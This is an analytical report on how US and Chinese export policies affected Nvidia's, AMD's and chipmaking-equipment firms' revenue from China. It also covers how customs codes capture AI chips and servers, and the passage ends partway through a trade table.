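In fiscal 2026 revenue from China fell by $5,371 million, or 21%. Revenue from everywhere else rose by 86%, from $105,449 million to $196,261 million. To see how much each change did to the share, hold China at its fiscal 2025 level and let the rest grow:

25,048 ÷ (25,048 + 196,261) = 11.3%

If Nvidia's Chinese revenue had stayed flat, China's share of its revenue would still have dropped from 19.2% to 11.3%. The fall in Chinese sales lowered it further, to 9.1%. By this calculation, growth elsewhere accounts for 7.9 points of the 10.1-point decline, or 78%.

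Growth outside China accounts for most of the decline in China's share whichever change is counted first, though the exact amount depends somewhat on the order. If China's revenue falls first and revenue from the rest of the world stays at its fiscal 2025 level, China's share falls to 15.7%, and growth elsewhere then accounts for the remaining 6.6 points, or 66% of the decline.

A flat $25.0 billion is a low benchmark, because demand for AI chips was growing in China too and Nvidia would probably have sold more there without the controls. Had revenue from China grown by 86%, as revenue elsewhere did, it would have reached $46.6 billion and the share would have stayed at 19.2%. Actual revenue was $26.9 billion below that, and by this measure the shortfall in China explains the whole drop in the share. Both calculations are correct, but one uses past revenue from China as the benchmark and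 the other uses growth elsewhere.

China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 21.9% in the April quarter of 2025 to 8.5% in the July quarter. If Chinese revenue had stayed at its April-quarter level of $9,659 million, the share would have been 18.4%, so the loss of Chinese sales caused about three-quarters of the drop. Other markets had little time to grow in three months, and a licence requirement had just taken Nvidia's main product off the Chinese market.

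### The H20

Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20 chips in the quarter to 27 April 2025, before the licence requirement of 9 April took effect. It said it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion, and forecast that the requirement would cost it about $8 billion in sales the next quarter.

Nvidia had built the H20 for China, so it had few other customers for the chip. The company took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and parts it had committed to buy. Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of the goods, was 60.5% that quarter and would have been about 71% without the charge.

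Revenue from China fell by $5,674 million in the next quarter. If companies headquartered in China bought all the H20s sold in the April quarter, the loss of those sales accounts for $4.6 billion of the drop, and lower sales of other products account for the remaining $1.1 billion. If Taiwanese server builders bought some of the H20s, sales of other products must have fallen by more than $1.1 billion.

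Sales did not recover after the United States eased its ban. The US government began granting H20 licences in August 2025, and Nvidia told investors that month that it might sell $2 billion to $5 billion of the chips in the quarter to October if political problems subsided. Sales under the licences had reached only about $50 million by the end of that quarter, according to Game Industry Library (2025).

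Nvidia has explained this in two ways. In November 2025 its finance chief, Colette Kress, said that "sizable purchase orders never materialized" and blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China, according to Climateer Investing's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025). In its August 2026 report, Nvidia wrote that the Chinese government had restricted the sales, and did not mention competitors there. A stronger American chip might win back customers who preferred Chinese chips, but a government that had stopped customers from buying earlier chips could stop them from buying that one too.

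Beijing took several steps to discourage purchases. Officials publicly asked whether the H20 contained built-in vulnerabilities, after American legislators had proposed bills requiring tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that the chip had any such vulnerabilities. On 15 September 2025 the antitrust regulator published a preliminary finding against the company, based on the terms on which China had approved its purchase of the networking firm Mellanox. The regulator reasoned that Nvidia had treated Chinese customers unfairly by selling them the degraded products that American law required. Nvidia also reports that a Chinese agency has endorsed standards for the computing power of data-centre chips per watt and relative to memory bandwidth, and that these standards could keep its products out of China even if Washington lifted its controls.

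### The H200

The H200 is a far stronger chip, so it should have been easier to sell. When Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow its sale to China, the Chinese government first asked companies how many they wanted. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, citing The Information, reports that officials from the state planning agency and the industry ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Officials were considering tying each company's import limit to how many domestic chips it also bought.

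The US government granted the first licences for H200 sales to China in February 2026, which Nvidia said covered small amounts for specific customers. It eventually approved sales to ten Chinese companies. The Chinese government restricted the sales, and in the first half of fiscal 2027 Nvidia took a $0.4 billion charge for excess H200 stock and purchase commitments.

Nvidia said it then shipped a fraction of the permitted quantity. In the quarter to July 2026, Hopper shipments to China made up less than 1% of its $89,023 million data-centre revenue, or less than $890 million. Nvidia also paid the whole 25% import tariff, because it could not pass any of it on to its customers.

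In the next quarter, sales of licensed Hopper products to China rose to $2.4 billion, about 2% of Nvidia's revenue. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes that the figure covers the Hopper generation and that Nvidia has not disclosed how much of it came from the H200. Some outlets nonetheless described the whole sum as H200 sales.

According to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, Reuters reported in early November that around 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, and that several big internet companies had each obtained about 10,000.

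These numbers are hard to reconcile with Nvidia's. At a rough price of $25,000 to $30,000 per chip, $2.4 billion buys 80,000 to 96,000 H200s, and 600,000 would cost $15 billion to $18 billion. Nvidia therefore cannot have counted most of the Hong Kong stock among its Chinese sales for that quarter. Either the chips still belonged to Nvidia or its distributors, or Nvidia booked the sales later, or Reuters' sources overstated the number. A stock that large would also mean that Washington's licences had grown well beyond the small amounts of the spring. The deliveries to internet companies are easier to reconcile with Nvidia's figures, since ten approved buyers with 10,000 chips each would have paid $2.5 billion to $3 billion.

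On 17 November 2026 Kress, by then interim chief executive, told analysts that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia also left all data-centre computing revenue from China out of its forecast for the next quarter (Mathur 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*). Kress's statement was new, but the omission alone would have meant little, because Nvidia had made the same assumption in its results for the quarter to April 2026 and then sold some Hopper chips in China the following quarter.

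In the days before the halt, Huang resigned on 12 November after reports of a relationship with a former executive of a Singapore customer under investigation for smuggling, and BIS released the remote-access rule on 16 November. A strategist at the broker Pepperstone told Agence France-Presse that Nvidia seemed to want to reassure regulators, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. The remote-access rule cannot have required the halt, because Nvidia already held licences for its H200 deliveries to approved buyers in China. Nvidia may also have had few deliveries left to stop. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told TechCrunch that China had largely refused them, as The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports.

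The halt has little effect on Nvidia's total revenue. The company forecast revenue of $130 billion, plus or minus 3%, for the quarter ending in January 2027. That $3.9 billion margin is larger than all licensed Hopper sales in the previous quarter.

Huang returned as chief executive on 23 November, after President Trump intervened. He had been Nvidia's main advocate of selling to China, but by 4 December the company had not announced any new shipments there. Resuming them now would be awkward. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December, members of both parties accused Huang of endangering national security, and he acknowledged that computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia chief acknowledges chip smuggling to China*.

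### Where the $7.9 billion of July 2026 came from

In the quarter to 26 July 2026, Nvidia took $7,880 million from customers headquartered in China, twice as much as a year earlier. The H200 licences cannot explain the jump, because Hopper shipments to China were worth less than $890 million. At least $6,990 million came from other sales, while Nvidia described itself as "effectively foreclosed" from China's market for data-centre computing.

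Nvidia names gaming and workstation GPUs as examples of uncontrolled products that it can still ship to China. It reports them under Edge Computing, a line that brought in $7,198 million worldwide that quarter. For these products alone to account for the missing $6,990 million, Chinese companies would have had to buy 97% of that line's worldwide sales, which is not believable because Nvidia sells gaming cards in every rich country.

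The growth is just as hard to explain this way. Revenue from China rose by $3,330 million in three months, while Edge Computing revenue worldwide rose by $829 million. Even if the whole $829 million had come from Chinese buyers, and Hopper shipments had gone from nothing to the maximum of $890 million, about $1.6 billion of the rise would remain unexplained. Chinese purchases of gaming and workstation chips could account for the rest only if customers elsewhere had cut theirs by the same amount. Some shift of this kind is possible, because Nvidia reported that expensive memory had slowed consumer PC sales while workstation sales were strong.

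The rest must have been data-centre products other than Hopper chips, most likely networking equipment. Nvidia sells the switches, cables and network cards that join thousands of chips into one system. It warns investors that Washington may put export controls on this equipment, which implies that much of it is not yet controlled. A Chinese company could use it with Nvidia chips it already owns or with Chinese chips. But Nvidia's quarterly report divides data-centre revenue by type of customer, so it doesn't show how much networking equipment went to China.

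The difference may also include hardware that Chinese companies bought for delivery abroad. The $7,880 million classifies sales by the location of the buyer's head office, whereas the figure of less than 1% covers shipments to China. If a Chinese server builder assembles machines in Mexico for an American client, Nvidia's sale counts only in the first figure. The same is true of a network switch that a Chinese internet company installs in Malaysia. The licence rules for Chinese-owned buyers abroad make large sales of Blackwell chips by this route unlikely, though Nvidia's figures neither confirm nor rule them out.

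If Chinese companies bought a third to a half of the Edge Computing products, they spent roughly $2.4 billion to $3.6 billion on them. That would leave $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion for networking and for hardware delivered abroad. These shares are guesses on the high side, but a third is conceivable because Chinese PC makers such as Lenovo also buy for customers abroad.

The filings are fairly strong evidence that the rise to 8.2% was not a return of the AI chip trade. They don't show how much of the $7.0 billion came from workstations, networking or sites abroad.

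If those other sales held steady in the quarter to October, the $2.4 billion of Hopper chips would bring revenue from China to between $9.4 billion and $10.3 billion, or 8% to 9% of the total. That share would be about the same as in July, even though sales of AI chips had grown at least 2.7-fold.

### Washington's limit and Beijing's

Nvidia needs permission from two governments to sell a controlled chip in China, and it needs a customer. Sales cannot exceed the smallest of three quantities:

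sales = min(L, P, D)

Nvidia's China revenue reflects only the smallest of three quantities, which are what Washington licenses, what Beijing lets in, and what Chinese companies would buy at Nvidia's price. If one government blocks the trade, a block by the other has no visible effect on revenue. The dates of the blocks help separate their effects, because the two governments did not always block the trade at the same time.

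Before 9 April 2025 the H20 needed no licence, and Beijing urged companies to buy domestic chips but did not stop them from buying Nvidia's. Sales were therefore limited by demand or by how much Nvidia could supply. From 9 April until the first licences in August, the US allowed no H20 sales to China, and this caused the loss in these months. Nvidia's estimates of the loss add up to $10.5 billion, with $2.5 billion it could not ship in April and $8 billion it expected to lose in the next quarter. The total is probably on the high side. Nvidia's entire revenue from China had averaged $6.3 billion a quarter in the year before, and the $8 billion estimate assumed that H20 sales alone would exceed this. The estimates may also have included early orders from customers who feared a ban, which would have reduced later sales in any case.

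From August 2025 Nvidia had licences to sell the H20 in China but hardly used them, so US rules were no longer the main limit on sales. Either Beijing or the customers held sales down, and Kress's first account included both. The H200 makes it easier to tell which. Nvidia again shipped less than its licences allowed, but this time several hundred thousand chips were waiting in Hong Kong, if the Reuters figure is even half right. Companies do not usually arrange deliveries on that scale without expecting buyers. Since Nvidia had both willing buyers and American licences, the remaining limit was Beijing's.

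Since August 2025, Chinese policy has explained more of the missing H20 and H200 revenue than American policy has. This is not true of stronger chips. Washington refused Nvidia's request to sell Blackwell chips in China and allowed no sales, so Beijing never had to decide whether to let them in. It might have been more willing to accept a chip that Chinese companies could not replace.

The two policies also reinforced each other. Officials in Beijing became suspicious of the H20 after American bills on tracking features, and the antitrust case centered on Nvidia's compliance with American rules. The Chinese government says it wants to depend less on American technology, and three years of controls had given it a reason to. An estimate that attributes everything after August 2025 to Beijing omits this interaction, though putting a dollar figure on it seems hard.

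### What Nvidia says it has lost

In August 2025 Huang estimated that China would be worth about $50 billion to Nvidia that year if the company could sell competitive products there, and that the market would grow 50% a year. His $50 billion figure became a standard argument against the controls. It is twice the largest annual revenue Nvidia has reported from China, but close to the $46.6 billion Nvidia would have earned there in fiscal 2026 if its Chinese business had grown as fast as the rest of its business.

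Both figures are based on the assumption that the Chinese government would have allowed purchases on that scale, and its treatment of the H20 and H200 gives reason to doubt this. On the other hand, the $46.6 billion starts from fiscal 2025, when Nvidia could sell only the H20 and weaker chips in China, so it already reflects earlier rules. Without any controls since 2022, the starting point would probably have been higher.

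Nvidia received $6,033 million in revenue from Chinese companies in the half-year when it sold almost no AI chips in China. Tom's Hardware wrote that the ban led Nvidia to lose "its entire Chinese market share", which fits data-centre AI chips but not the company as a whole.

A chip shortage also makes it harder to tell how much revenue Nvidia lost. The company reported supply constraints in August 2026, so a chip it did not make for China could free factory capacity for a customer elsewhere. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the remote-access rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the next year. After the rule came out, Kress replied that there was enough unmet demand for the new Vera Rubin systems to leave total revenue unaffected, according to The Vanguard USA. If Kress is right, much of Nvidia's lost sales in China did not reduce its total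 revenue either.

Other customers did not want most of the H20s that Nvidia had already built, so the $4.5 billion charge was a real loss, equal to about 2% of fiscal 2026 revenue. Nvidia also took a $0.4 billion charge for the H200. These charges are the only part of the damage that appears directly in its accounts, and Nvidia later recovered some of the loss by selling written-down stock.

Nvidia told investors in August 2026 that its exclusion from China had helped rivals build larger groups of developers and customers, with which they could challenge it worldwide. This claim cannot yet be tested with revenue figures, because the effect would appear years later and in other countries.

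Several senators complain instead that Nvidia sold China too much. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, said that Nvidia had sold China nearly a million advanced chips, some of them to Chinese military companies (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). She did not specify the model or the years in her opening statement. At around $12,000 each, a commonly quoted price, a million H20s would have brought in $12 billion, about half of Nvidia's revenue from China in fiscal 2025. Her total is therefore plausible even if it counts only H20s, which Nvidia could sell without a licence until April 2025.

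## China's share at other chip firms and at toolmakers

Most large American chip firms earn a larger share of their revenue in China than Nvidia now does, but they sell few AI chips there. The table uses one annual report from each of six firms. Only AMD's report is the company's latest, so the other rows are a better guide to what kind of business each firm does in China than to how large that business is now.

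| Firm and year | Basis | China share | What the China revenue mostly consists of |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD, 2025 | Billing | 22% | PC and server processors, gaming chips; AI chips perhaps a sixth |
| Intel, 2024 | Billing | 29% | PC and server processors; AI chips about 3% at most |
| Broadcom, year to November 2024 | Ship-to | 20% | Wireless and networking chips, many for products that Chinese factories export |
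| Qualcomm, year to September 2024 | Headquarters | 46% | Phone chips and patent licences |
| Marvell, year to February 2025 | Ship-to | 43% | Chips for networking and storage equipment built in China |
| Micron, year to August 2024 | Headquarters, without Hong Kong | 12% | Memory for phones, PCs and other devices |

The firms do not split their China revenue by product, so the last column is inferred from what each firm makes. AI chips' share of that revenue is easier to bound for Intel, which said in late 2024 that its Gaudi AI chips would miss a worldwide sales goal of $500 million for the year. Even if Chinese customers had bought $500 million of them, that would be about 3% of the $15.5 billion that Intel billed to China.

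Qualcomm has the highest share but almost no exposure to the AI chip rules, because its Chinese customers are phone makers such as Xiaomi and Oppo. Until fiscal 2023, Qualcomm assigned most sales to the country of delivery and reported 62% for China, which included chips that foreign phone brands had sent to Chinese assembly plants. It then began assigning sales by the location of customers' headquarters. This lowered its China share by excluding those chips, whereas Nvidia's China share rose when it made the same change two years later.

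Marvell's 43% China share is even more misleading. Marvell sells chips for the optical modules that link servers in a data centre, and Chinese manufacturers build many of those modules for American cloud companies. A chip counted as a sale to China can therefore end up in a data centre in the United States.

Multiplying China's share of a company's revenue by the fraction of its Chinese sales that needs a licence gives a rough measure of its exposure. In the quarter to April 2025, China accounted for 21.9% of Nvidia's revenue and the H20 made up about 48% of its Chinese sales, assuming Chinese companies bought all the H20s, so a single letter from BIS put 10.4% of Nvidia's revenue at risk. China's share of Intel's revenue was higher, but the same calculation gives less than 1%.

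China's share of revenue leaves out sales that a rule has already stopped. Blackwell chips, for instance, add nothing to Nvidia's China share, however much Chinese companies would have paid for them. The measure also misses losses at suppliers further up the chain. Micron sells high-bandwidth memory to American chip designers, and if BIS refuses those designers a licence for China, the lost memory order reduces Micron's American revenue.

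### AMD and the MI308

AMD still reports revenue by billing location, which Nvidia stopped doing in 2025. According to *Segment Reporting*, a note to its 2025 accounts, AMD billed $7,751 million to China and Hong Kong that year, out of a total of $34,639 million. Their share was 15.1% in 2023, 24.2% in 2024 and 22.4% in 2025. AMD also billed $4,284 million to Singapore in 2025, some of which may have come from Chinese companies. If all of it had, the 2025 share would have been 35%.

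AMD's sales to China rose by $1.5 billion, or 24%, in 2025, although for months it could not sell the AI chip it had designed for China. That chip, the MI308, was meant to stay within the American limits, as was Nvidia's H20, but in April 2025 the US government required a licence for both. AMD estimated that this would reduce its 2025 revenue by $1.5 billion to $1.8 billion, mostly in the second and third quarters, according to Quartz's *The new bottleneck in the AI race* (2025). With that revenue, China's share of AMD's sales would have been about 26%, provided that Beijing had let the chips in.

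In the second quarter AMD took a charge of about $800 million for MI308 stock and related costs. Its adjusted gross margin was 43%, and AMD (2025) reported that it would have been about 54% without the charge. The charge equalled 10.4% of that quarter's revenue. Nvidia's $4.5 billion charge for the H20 one quarter earlier was a similar share of its revenue, 10.2%, although AMD's AI chip business was a small fraction of the size of Nvidia's.

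The licences came slowly. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, told investors in August that approval might take "a few quarters". AMD had no MI308 revenue from China in the third quarter. TrendForce, a market research firm, reported from the earnings call that by early November AMD held some licences but still left the chip out of its forecast because it was unsure of Chinese demand.

Shipments began in the fourth quarter and totaled about $390 million, according to AMD. The company then reversed about $360 million of the earlier charge, which left a net cost of about $440 million for the year. AMD's *Form 10-K* for 2025 explains that when a firm sells stock it has already written down, it records the revenue with little or no cost against it. The reported profit on the first licensed sales was therefore unusually high. The 15% that officials expected from licensed sales would come to about $59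 million.

By these figures, AI chips would have brought in at most about $1.3 billion of AMD's $7,751 million in China revenue, or about a sixth, and under 4% of its total revenue. The fourth quarter contributed $390 million and the third nothing. AMD needed no licence before April, and if it was selling at the rate of its estimated lost sales, the first quarter brought in at most about $900 million. The rest of its China revenue came from processors for PCs and servers and from gaming chips, which Chinese companies could buy throughout.

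AMD has said little about its 2026 sales in China. TrendForce (2026), citing Nikkei, reports that in February AMD planned to ship another $100 million of MI308s there by the end of March, about 1% of that quarter's revenue, and assumed no further Chinese sales of the chip. AMD had also applied for licences for the MI325, the stronger chip that the January 2026 rule made licensable.

AMD did receive approval to sell more. In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licence records covering applications made between December 2025 and May 2026. Exporters had applied to send China 3.4 million AI chips, and BIS had approved 879,868, about a quarter. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) lists approvals for AMD to sell about 75,000 chips each to companies belonging to ByteDance, Tencent and the ride-hailing firm DiDi. At an assumed $15,000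 per chip, the three orders would be worth $3.4 billion, more than eight times AMD's licensed sales in late 2025. The records mark these orders as "not shipped", but that status may be out of date, since Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips in the quarter to October.

AMD will publish its 2026 revenue by country in its next annual report, early in 2027, because the American accounting standard requires these figures only once a year. China's share is likely to be lower than in 2025. AMD's revenue was $10,253 million in the first quarter and $11,536 million in the second (AMD 2026). It was $13,377 million in the third, with about $17 billion forecast for the fourth, according to Infobae's *AMD prevé ingresos de 17.000 millones de dólares en el cuarto trimestre* (2026). If the year's total is about $52.2 billion and sales to China hold at their 2025 level, China's share would drop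 to 15% even without any new rule. AMD named five American companies as the first users of its new AI server racks: Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle.

### Controls on the machines that make chips

BIS also restricts the machines a Chinese factory would need to make its own advanced chips. The sales figures for chipmaking equipment are much larger, and five firms dominate the market. ASML, in the Netherlands, makes lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon wafers with light. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan make most of the equipment that deposits, etches and inspects the layers of a chip.

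The rule of October 2022 required a licence to supply any factory in China that made logic chips of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or better, working memory (DRAM) with a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less, or flash memory with 128 layers or more. BIS presumed that it would refuse licences for Chinese-owned factories and reviewed foreign-owned ones case by case. American toolmakers could still supply factories that made older kinds of chips.

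Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own controls on chipmaking equipment during 2023. The Dutch government had never let ASML sell China its most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. From September 2023 ASML also needed a licence to export its better immersion machines, which print through a film of water, and a year later it needed one for two older immersion models. One of those two, the NXT:1980Di, was still among the machines ASML could sell to China in October 2025, according to Heise's *Lithography systems* (2025). BIS added more types of equipment and about 140 companies to its lists in December 2024.

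Each revision extended the controls to less advanced machines, so a Chinese factory that wanted a machine that was still permitted had a reason to take delivery before the next revision. A rule cannot remove a machine already in the factory, although it can cut off spare parts and servicing.

All five toolmakers report revenue by the location of the customer's factory, which is in effect the ship-to basis. ASML's shares count only machine sales, while the others' include servicing.

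| Firm | Before the rules | Peak | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | 16% (2021) | 49% (first half of 2024) | 23% (quarter to September 2026) |
| Applied Materials | 33% (year to October 2021) | 45% (quarter to January 2024) | 25% (quarter to October 2026) |
| Lam Research | 31% (year to June 2022) | 48% (quarter to September 2023) | 35% (quarter to September 2026) |
| KLA | 29% (year to June 2022) | 43% (year to June 2024) | 33% (year to June 2025) |
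| Tokyo Electron | About 28% (year to March 2022) | 50% (quarter to June 2024) | About 40% (year to March 2025) |

China's share of sales rose steeply at all five toolmakers after the United States began restricting the trade. A US House committee calculated in October 2025 that Chinese buyers spent $38 billion with these firms in 2024, 66% more than in 2022 and about 39% of the firms' combined sales. The committee concluded that the toolmakers were strengthening China's chip industry and supporting its military, and called for tighter controls, The Edge Singapore reported.

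### Stockpiling or ordinary growth

If Chinese factories were buying ahead of the rules, sales should rise before each new restriction and fall afterwards. If they were expanding instead, their purchases should be steadier and continue once the restrictions were in place.

ASML's 2023 sales are consistent with Chinese customers buying ahead of export controls. China's share of its machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter to 24% in the second and 46% in the third, when the Dutch licence rule took effect. The timing alone doesn't rule out ASML's explanation, which was that it was working through a backlog. ASML said it had been able to fill fewer than half of its Chinese orders in the previous two years, and turned to the rest when customers elsewhere postponed deliveries during a slump in the memory market. If so, the machines had been ordered long before, and some of the rise in China's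 share came from weak sales in other countries.

China's share stayed high through the third quarter of 2024, long after the better immersion machines had become unavailable, then fell to 27% in the fourth, the quarter after the second Dutch restriction. In 2025 it rose from 27% in the second quarter to 42% in the third, with no new Dutch rule. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, dismissed the idea of stockpiling at the time, according to Parameter's *ASML stock surges on earnings beat while China concerns emerge*. A year later he credited "intrinsic demand" for mainstream logic and memory chips and the opening of new factories (Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is 'Pretty Low'* (2026)). Toolmakers have an interest in this account, since reports of stockpiling give legislators a reason to tighten the rules sooner.

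Sales after the peak are better evidence than the sellers' statements about it. ASML (2025) warned that its China sales would "decline significantly" in 2026. They have fallen, but proportionally far less than China's share of its machine sales. ICT Business' *ASML Expects Significant Sales Drop in China* (2025) reports that share as 47% in the third quarter of 2024 and 42% a year later, and Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) reports 23% in the third quarter of 2026. Multiplying the shares by ASML's machine sales in those quarters gives China sales of about €2.8 billion, €2.3 billion and €1.9 billion.

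China's share fell by 19 points between the last two of these quarters. About 15 of those points came from growth elsewhere, since the share would have fallen to 27% even if Chinese purchases had stayed at €2.3 billion. Factories in Taiwan and South Korea, which make most of the world's AI processors and their memory, bought 63% of ASML's machines in the latest quarter. EUV machines, which China cannot buy, brought in €4.1 billion of the €8.4 billion total, and China bought about 45% of the rest.

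China's share of Applied Materials' revenue fell to 25% in the quarter to October 2026, from 29% a year earlier, even though sales there rose by about 35% to $2.64 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Applied Materials forecasts quarterly revenue above estimates on strong AI chip demand* (2026). Revenue from all other countries grew faster, by about 60%. Zacks' *AMAT Q4 Earnings Beat on Record Semiconductor Systems Sales* (2026) reports record sales in Korea and Taiwan.

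This counts against stockpiling as the main cause. A factory that had bought several years' worth of machines in 2023 and 2024 should be buying much less by late 2026, but Applied Materials' Chinese customers are buying more. The Chinese foundry SMIC also reported using about 96% of its capacity in the third quarter of 2025, so its installed machines were not idle. High utilisation doesn't rule out stockpiling, though, because machines still in their crates do not count as capacity.

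Advance buying may not be over. Lam Research (2026) reports that China's share of its revenue rose from 26% to 35% in the quarter to 27 September 2026. Revenue from China rose from about $1.7 billion to $2.9 billion, which accounted for three-quarters of the firm's growth that quarter. Its finance chief, Doug Bettinger, expects a marked fall in the December quarter, "driven by the domestic customers in China", according to Asianet Newsable's *LRCX Stock Tumbles Overnight Despite Record Profits*.

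A suspended rule could explain the dates. In September 2025 BIS extended its blacklist to companies at least half-owned by a firm already on it, then suspended the extension for a year, until November 2026. Chinese buyers who feared the rule would return had a reason to take delivery by that autumn. Bettinger did not offer this explanation, and a few large orders can change a toolmaker's quarterly results by as much.

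Buying ahead of the rules best explains why purchases bunched, especially in 2023. Factory growth explains why they have stayed well above their 2021 level, even at ASML, where they have fallen for two years. The two causes are hard to separate. In 2024, China's government set up a third state chip fund, worth 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), largely because the controls had made the supply of foreign chips unreliable. Sales to a new factory built with this money appear as ordinary growth in the toolmakers' accounts, but the factory might not exist without the export rules.

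### What a delivery address tells, and what it leaves out

Unlike most Nvidia chips, chipmaking equipment goes directly from the manufacturer to the factory that will use it, where the manufacturer's engineers install and service it. Nearly all the equipment, spare parts and servicing in Applied Materials' reported $2.64 billion of sales to China therefore went to factories there. Nvidia's sales figures don't reliably show how many of its chips are in any given country.

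Toolmakers' sales to China include machines for foreign-owned factories there. Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an, SK Hynix makes memory in Wuxi and Dalian, and TSMC has plants in Nanjing and Shanghai. At Lam Research, Bettinger expects multinational customers in China to remain reasonably strong while domestic ones cut back. If, for example, a quarter of Lam's sales to China in the September quarter went to foreign-owned factories, Chinese-owned ones provided about 26% of its revenue, compared with the 35% its table lists for China as a whole.

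BIS treats Chinese chipmakers and foreign-owned plants in China differently, so toolmakers' combined China share is a poor measure of how much revenue a new rule could cost them. For years, Samsung and SK Hynix could bring American tools into their Chinese plants under a standing permission. In August 2025, BIS announced that it would withdraw this permission at the end of the year, then granted annual approvals for 2026. If BIS refused to renew them, toolmakers' China share would fall even if their sales to Chinese companies did not change.

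A delivery to China also does not show what the machine will make. The same immersion machine can print chips for cars or, with repeated exposures, far more advanced ones. A buyer can also move equipment from a permitted factory to a restricted one nearby. BIS requires a licence for such a move, but the toolmaker's accounts will not reflect it because the sale has already been booked.

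## Customs statistics on AI chips and servers

Customs offices record the movement of goods, which company accounts leave out. For each shipment, a trader declares a product code, a value, a quantity or weight, and a country. Export records show the destination known to the exporter at departure. Most countries list imports by origin, meaning where the goods were made, regardless of which port they last left. The published totals do not identify the chip's designer, the invoice address or the buyer's head office.

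In the earlier example of a $100 million server order for a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia, Taiwan's customs office would correctly record $100 million of computers exported to Malaysia. The entry would not show that the machines belonged to a Chinese company or contained Nvidia chips.

### Four codes for one chip

Customs offices sort goods by the Harmonized System (HS), whose six-digit codes mean the same in every country that uses it. Governments add further digits for their own tariffs. An Nvidia GPU can fall under any of four six-digit codes, depending on how much other hardware it is assembled with when it crosses the border.

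| Code | Official category | AI hardware that travels under it | What else it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8542.31 | Processors and controllers (integrated circuits) | A bare GPU | Processors for PCs, phones, cars and appliances |
| 8473.30 | Parts and accessories of computers | Graphics cards and plug-in accelerators | Ordinary computer parts |
| 8471.80 | Other units of computers | Nvidia's HGX baseboards, which carry several GPUs | Other add-on units |
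| 8471.50 | Processing units | Complete servers, such as Nvidia's DGX | Servers without AI chips |

*The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (de Soyres, Haag and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve Board note, measures AI trade by adding up the last three codes. U.S. customs rulings are consistent with this grouping. *The classification, country of origin, and eligibility under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (U.S. Customs and Border Protection, 2026) puts Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs, under 8471.50. An earlier ruling, *The tariff classification of the Reconfigurable Dataflow Unit from China* (U.S. Customs and Border Protection, 2022), put an AI accelerator that connects to a host server under 8473.30.

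The United States has a ten-digit customs code just for GPUs, but it is of little use for measuring GPU imports. De Soyres and colleagues found that imports under the code were far smaller than TSMC's output for Nvidia would suggest, probably because most GPUs are already on a board or in a server when they cross the border.

Officials had the same difficulty in January 2026, when the Trump administration put a 25% tariff on certain AI chips. The tariff applies to the three computer codes but adds technical limits, because the codes alone would have covered every server. According to the annex as reprinted by the customs broker GOMSA (2026), one set of limits is a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and a memory bandwidth above 4,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 meets both limits. The H100 has the same TPP but slower memory, so it is not covered. Importers can apply this test to individual products,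 but it can't be applied to the monthly trade tables.

Estimates of the AI trade therefore depend heavily on the choice of codes. The World Trade Organization counts roughly 100 product lines as AI-related, including raw silicon and chipmaking machines, which together make up about 15% of world goods trade. The three codes make up about 2%. *Trade in AI-Related Products* (Waugh, 2026) used a language model to identify the ten-digit US codes for products used to build and run AI infrastructure. It found that these products made up 23% of US imports in 2025, and that imports of them had grown by 73% since 2023, against 3% for everything else. A broad definition suits Waugh's question, which is how much the AI boom adds to US trade, but it would obscure changes in the trade in restricted chips.

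### Both ends of the same trade

An analyst can check a customs figure against the partner country's record of the same trade. For chips that may have passed through Malaysia, the analyst can first compare Taiwan's reported exports to Malaysia with Malaysia's reported imports from Taiwan. If the two roughly agree, the goods arrived. Subtracting what Malaysia reports sending on to China, Hong Kong and elsewhere from those imports gives a rough estimate of how much hardware stayed. The same steps work for Singapore and Hong Kong.

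China's customs records are a weak check on the final shipment into China, because they list imports by country of origin. A Taiwanese server that arrives from Malaysia counts as an import from Taiwan. The H200s that Nvidia sent to China under licence had to pass through an American laboratory first, so Taiwan's exporters would declare them as bound for the United States, while Chinese customs would list them as Taiwanese goods.

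Trade between Taiwan and the United States shows how well the method works on an open route, where nobody has much reason to hide AI servers. The figures below are January to July 2025 totals of the monthly data in the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom, Accessible Data* (2026).

| Code | Taiwan's reported exports to the US ($ billion) | US reported imports from Taiwan ($ billion) |
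|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 (servers) | 19.1 | 27.6 |
| 8471.80 (other units) | 32.7 | 8.8 |
| 8473.30 (parts) | 9.6 | 23.0 |
| Total | 61.5 | 59.4 |

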